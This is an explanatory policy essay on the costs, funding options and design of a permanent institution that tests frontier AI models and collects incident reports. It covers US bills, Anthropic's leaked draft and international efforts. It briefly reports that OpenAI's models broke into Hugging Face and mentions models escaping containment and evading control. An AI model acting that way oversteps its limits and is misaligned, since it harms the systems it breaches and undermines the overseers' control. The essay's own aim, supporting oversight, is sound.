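This estimate covers a national institute that tests the leading models, collects incident reports and publishes its findings. It leaves out inspections abroad and emergency response.

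| Item | Assumption | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 people at $300,000 each, including pensions, offices and travel | 60.0 |
| Running tests | 24 models a year, 500 tasks, 6 attempts at each, $200 an attempt | 14.4 |
| Computing for its own experiments | 1,000 rented chips at $3 an hour, all year | 26.3 |
| Human comparisons | 300 new tasks, 3 people on each, 40 hours, $150 an hour | 5.4 |
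| Security | A fifth of everything above | 21.2 |
| Total | | 127.3 |

The six attempts follow METR's practice, but most of the other numbers are guesses. With half the staff, half the models and no chips of its own, the institute would cost about $50 million. With 400 people at $500,000 each, 5,000 chips and test attempts at $1,000 each, it would cost about $490 million.

The total is about $640,000 per employee. The CTBTO had 340 staff in July 2025, so its budget is about $410,000 per employee, but it doesn't have to rent AI chips. Britain's AI Security Institute spends up to $800,000 per technical employee. The estimate is therefore plausible, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

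Funding for asteroid defence has been less steady. NASA spent $137.8 million on it in 2023 and $296.7 million in 2024, of which $255.7 million went to the NEO Surveyor telescope, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). After the telescope launches, NASA expects to spend between $74 million and $84 million a year. An AI monitor would probably cost more than that, and its costs would not fall as NASA expects its own to.

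Testing costs might well rise. If the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling every four months, the tests will have to be eight times as long after a year. If the cost of an attempt rose in proportion, running tests would cost $115 million instead of $14.4 million, and the whole budget would nearly double. Cheaper computing would offset some of this, but if the budget stayed fixed, the monitor would soon be testing models on tasks that were too easy for them.

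American lawmakers have considered smaller sums. The House committee bill on the Commerce Department's AI centre would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reports. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

### Appropriations, dues and levies

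A yearly appropriation is the simplest way to pay, and it lets elected politicians move money quickly when a risk grows. But supporters have to win the same argument every year. The Planetary Society reports that Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NASA's science for 2026, and that the White House proposed a new cut of 46% in April. NASA's science has organised supporters who oppose these cuts, while an AI monitor would start with few.

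The American AI centre is exposed to the same process. For 2026, lawmakers told its parent agency, NIST, to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. Because the centre's figure is only a maximum, NIST could give it less and still comply.

The White House wants to cut NIST's funding from $1,847 million to $854 million for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Part of the cut is to construction, but NIST's main research account would also lose 42%. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $1.1 billion instead. The funding is not settled, and the temporary law that now funds these agencies expires on 11 December,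 according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Assessed contributions would suit an international hub better because some governments treat them as unavoidable. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes Canada's payment to the test-ban organisation as "a legally binding obligation of membership" and not a yearly choice.

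Other governments pay late or not at all, and nobody can force them. UN members owed $760 million at the end of 2024, according to Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025). The UN also had to credit $300 million back to its members at the start of 2026, which worsened its cash shortage. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has asked the test-ban organisation to share its plans for what to do if dues stay unpaid.

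Dues are also slow to grow. In late 2025 the test-ban organisation's members decided to freeze its budget for two years without allowing for inflation, according to CTBTO (2026). A freeze like this would harm an AI monitor within months, much faster than it harms a seismic network. The biggest payers would also have a lot of power. On the UN's scale the United States owes 22% and China 20%, so a hub with a budget of $127 million a year would lose more than $25 million a year if either refused to pay.

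The third option is to charge the developers. From January 2027, New York will require developers of frontier models with yearly revenue of at least $500 million to pay a pro rata share of the running costs of the state's new oversight office, and the state can recover unpaid amounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If the companies covered by a national levy had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a $127 million monitor would cost them about 0.13% of that revenue. Makers of flu vaccines already pay a similarly small share towards influenza surveillance.

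When a levy has only a handful of payers, the monitor's funding depends on each one, and each may expect a say in how the monitor spends it. A levy also doesn't stop the department that houses the monitor from shrinking it, as the Treasury did to the Office of Financial Research. New York's levy is also at risk because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and bills in Congress would override those laws.

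For a national monitor, a levy still looks best, provided the law sets the monitor's budget for several years at a time and forbids its host to withhold the money. An international hub has little alternative to dues, so it should keep its costs low and leave expensive testing to national institutes.

### What has to be ready before a crisis

AI policy in the summer of 2026 followed Kingdon's theory of policy windows fairly closely. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were already circulating a draft bill in June. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for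 advanced AI* (2026).

The timing was a coincidence, but the text was ready because it had been deliberately prepared in advance. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the summer's incidents and employees' warnings of disaster changed the politics, so that Congress could now pass something stronger than a bill written in June. The incidents were mild by Birkland's standard, since they injured nobody. A deadly incident would probably make stronger measures possible, but for a shorter time.

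Besides a bill, supporters need a price, which Obernolte did not have in June, and tests that work before a crisis begins. Without those, a frightened government tends to buy whatever it can install quickly, as the United States did with BioWatch.

### Public opinion and the new Congress

Public support helps a monitoring institution mostly when politicians think they could lose votes by ignoring it. Asteroid monitoring stayed short of staff despite wide support. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development, though they gave up nothing by saying so.

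Evidence of that is limited so far. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer, a news site about AI, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry fared badly while pro-safety groups did well, which members of Congress will have noticed.

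In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A subpoena could get documents from a company that no state law requires it to share. But a subpoena works only once, and committees move on to other subjects, so hearings are better for building the case for a monitor than for replacing one.

A Democratic Congress could raise the AI centre's budget in 2027 even if a full safety law stalls. Passing that law would be harder, since President Trump would still have to sign it. Funding may be easier to win than new powers because Congress has to pass spending laws every year, and the president rarely wants to veto a whole one over a small item. The centre also has support in both parties, as the House committee showed by approving its bill unanimously.

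### Anthropic's leaked draft

AI companies increasingly say they want federal rules, but they also try to shape them. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, as summarised in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

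That last rule is a written alarm procedure with a named recipient, which the American centre lacks. But it is slow, because an imminent risk may cause harm within three days. California allows only 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

The rest of the draft would be a weak basis for monitoring. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Hashim says the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft would also override state incident-reporting laws, which require some of the few reports companies must now file. To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

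Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what it wants. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that nobody circulates their ideal law, but thinks it is a bad sign that Anthropic would offer this draft as a starting point. Hashim, another critic, finds some parts better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on models that escape containment.

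Company support therefore helps to start a monitor, but companies' preferences are a poor guide to its design. Companies benefit from a single national rule and from being able to say that somebody has checked their models, but much less from a regulator that can raise its standards later. Supporters of a monitor should probably accept the industry's help with access and funding, but not with writing the rules on evaluators.

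### Rivalry with China

The budget request that would halve NIST's funding would also nearly double funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, from $235 million to $450 million. The bureau controls exports of advanced chips and other technology. The Senate committee's bill would give the bureau $414.2 million to protect such technology "from foreign adversaries". The requested increase of $215 million is much more than the AI monitor estimated above would cost.

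Rivalry makes governments more willing to spend, and it may be the easiest way to get American money for monitoring. The United States could use intelligence funds for tests of Chinese models, estimates of China's computing power and studies of how models evade control, much as the Pentagon paid for seismology.

But a monitor that governments fund because of rivalry with China would scrutinize Chinese models most closely, although the most capable models are American. The American government might also be less willing to hear bad news about its own companies, since pausing their work would seem to help China. Funding given for this reason would need an explicit condition that the monitor apply the same tests to American models.

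### The UN's deadline and the Paris Call

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to see the framework through, and the UN is short of money.

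A year is too short to negotiate a treaty with inspectors, since even the flu-sharing agreement took four. But governments could use the deadline to create an expert group, agree on what counts as a serious incident and name an office in each country to receive warnings. Those steps cost little and require little trust between China and the United States.

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, already promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

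Sharing alerts could still be useful among those who did sign, since their test environments may have the same flaws. The signatories would need contacts who answer at night, a definition of "serious", and a staff of perhaps five or ten people. If no government offers to pay for that small office, that would suggest the promise is worth little.

### Who would use the data in a quiet year

Software defenders are the most promising regular users. They need to know which attacks the newest models can carry out so that they can decide which flaws to fix first. They have also shown that they will defend a public service. The nonprofit MITRE runs the CVE programme, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. On 15 April 2025 it warned that its US government contract would end the next day. Security specialists protested at once, and within about a day the government extended the contract by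 eleven months. The House committee has also approved a bill for a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, which could attract similar support.

Insurers have a financial reason to want incident figures. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, partly because they could not estimate the losses. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how many times AI agents cause damage per million tasks and how much each case costs. A monitor that collected near misses could supply the damage rate much sooner than court cases would. Many insurance contracts renew on 1 January, so insurers would care whether a report due every autumn arrived on time. They would be less interested in the worst catastrophes, which no policy could cover.

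Regulators of banks, hospitals and power grids will have to judge AI systems with or without help. Few can afford their own evaluators, and a shared monitor would spare each of them from building a small, bad one. But regulators are weaker defenders of the monitor's funding than private users, because the government that cuts it can also tell them to keep quiet.

The armed forces are the richest potential customer. They want to know whether a model will follow orders under pressure and what a rival's models can do. They could fund a monitoring institution for decades, but they would also want to classify the results. It would be safer if they bought extra tests from a civilian institution than if they owned it.

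### Objections to a standing monitor

Some people who want to stop the race to build more powerful AI think a monitor would make the race look respectable, because companies could point to the inspectors and carry on. History gives this worry some support. The nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades after the 1963 ban, while detection improved. But a halt would need monitoring even more than a race does, because no government would stop its own companies for long without some way of seeing whether others had stopped too. Seismology eventually made a full test ban credible in this way. A monitor could still become a substitute for action, so the law that creates it should specify which findings oblige a company to stop.

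Others fear that oversight will entrench the largest companies. A $5 million audit takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. New York and the FRONTIER Act both reduce this disadvantage by giving larger developers heavier duties, and a levy in proportion to revenue would also charge larger companies more. A public monitor that pays for its own tests would be cheaper for a small company than hiring an auditor. These measures do more to address cost than influence, because large companies can send more people to the meetings where officials choose the tests.

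The case for spending public money on an AI monitor is stronger when it rests on smaller harms than on a speculative catastrophe. A monitor costing $127 million a year would break even if it prevented one incident every eight years that did $1 billion in damage, the figure at which a risk starts to count as catastrophic under California's law. After the break-ins of 2026, an incident of that size is easy to imagine. The monitor would also break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by about 1 in 8,000. That argument persuades few sceptics, because nobody can calculate the risk the way astronomers calculate an orbit, nobody knows how much a monitor would lower it, and a large enough imaginary disaster can justify any expense.

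The last objection is that AI moves too fast for a permanent body. New monitors can be slow to start, as the Office of Financial Research was. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI by itself, might arrive in 2027. If it does, an institution that needs a new law, a building and two years of hiring will open too late.

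But a temporary body would be slower still, since it would have to recruit staff, obtain security clearances and negotiate access again for each crisis. The influenza network has lasted even though its targets keep changing. An AI monitor needs permanent staff, permanent funding and a permanent right to see models, but its tests can change every month. This requires a law that lets the monitor rewrite its own methods. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, made a similar point about Anthropic's draft, saying that if Congress overrides state laws, it should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time". Because Clark may be right, governments should begin by expanding the institutes they already have, which can hire people and rent chips now.
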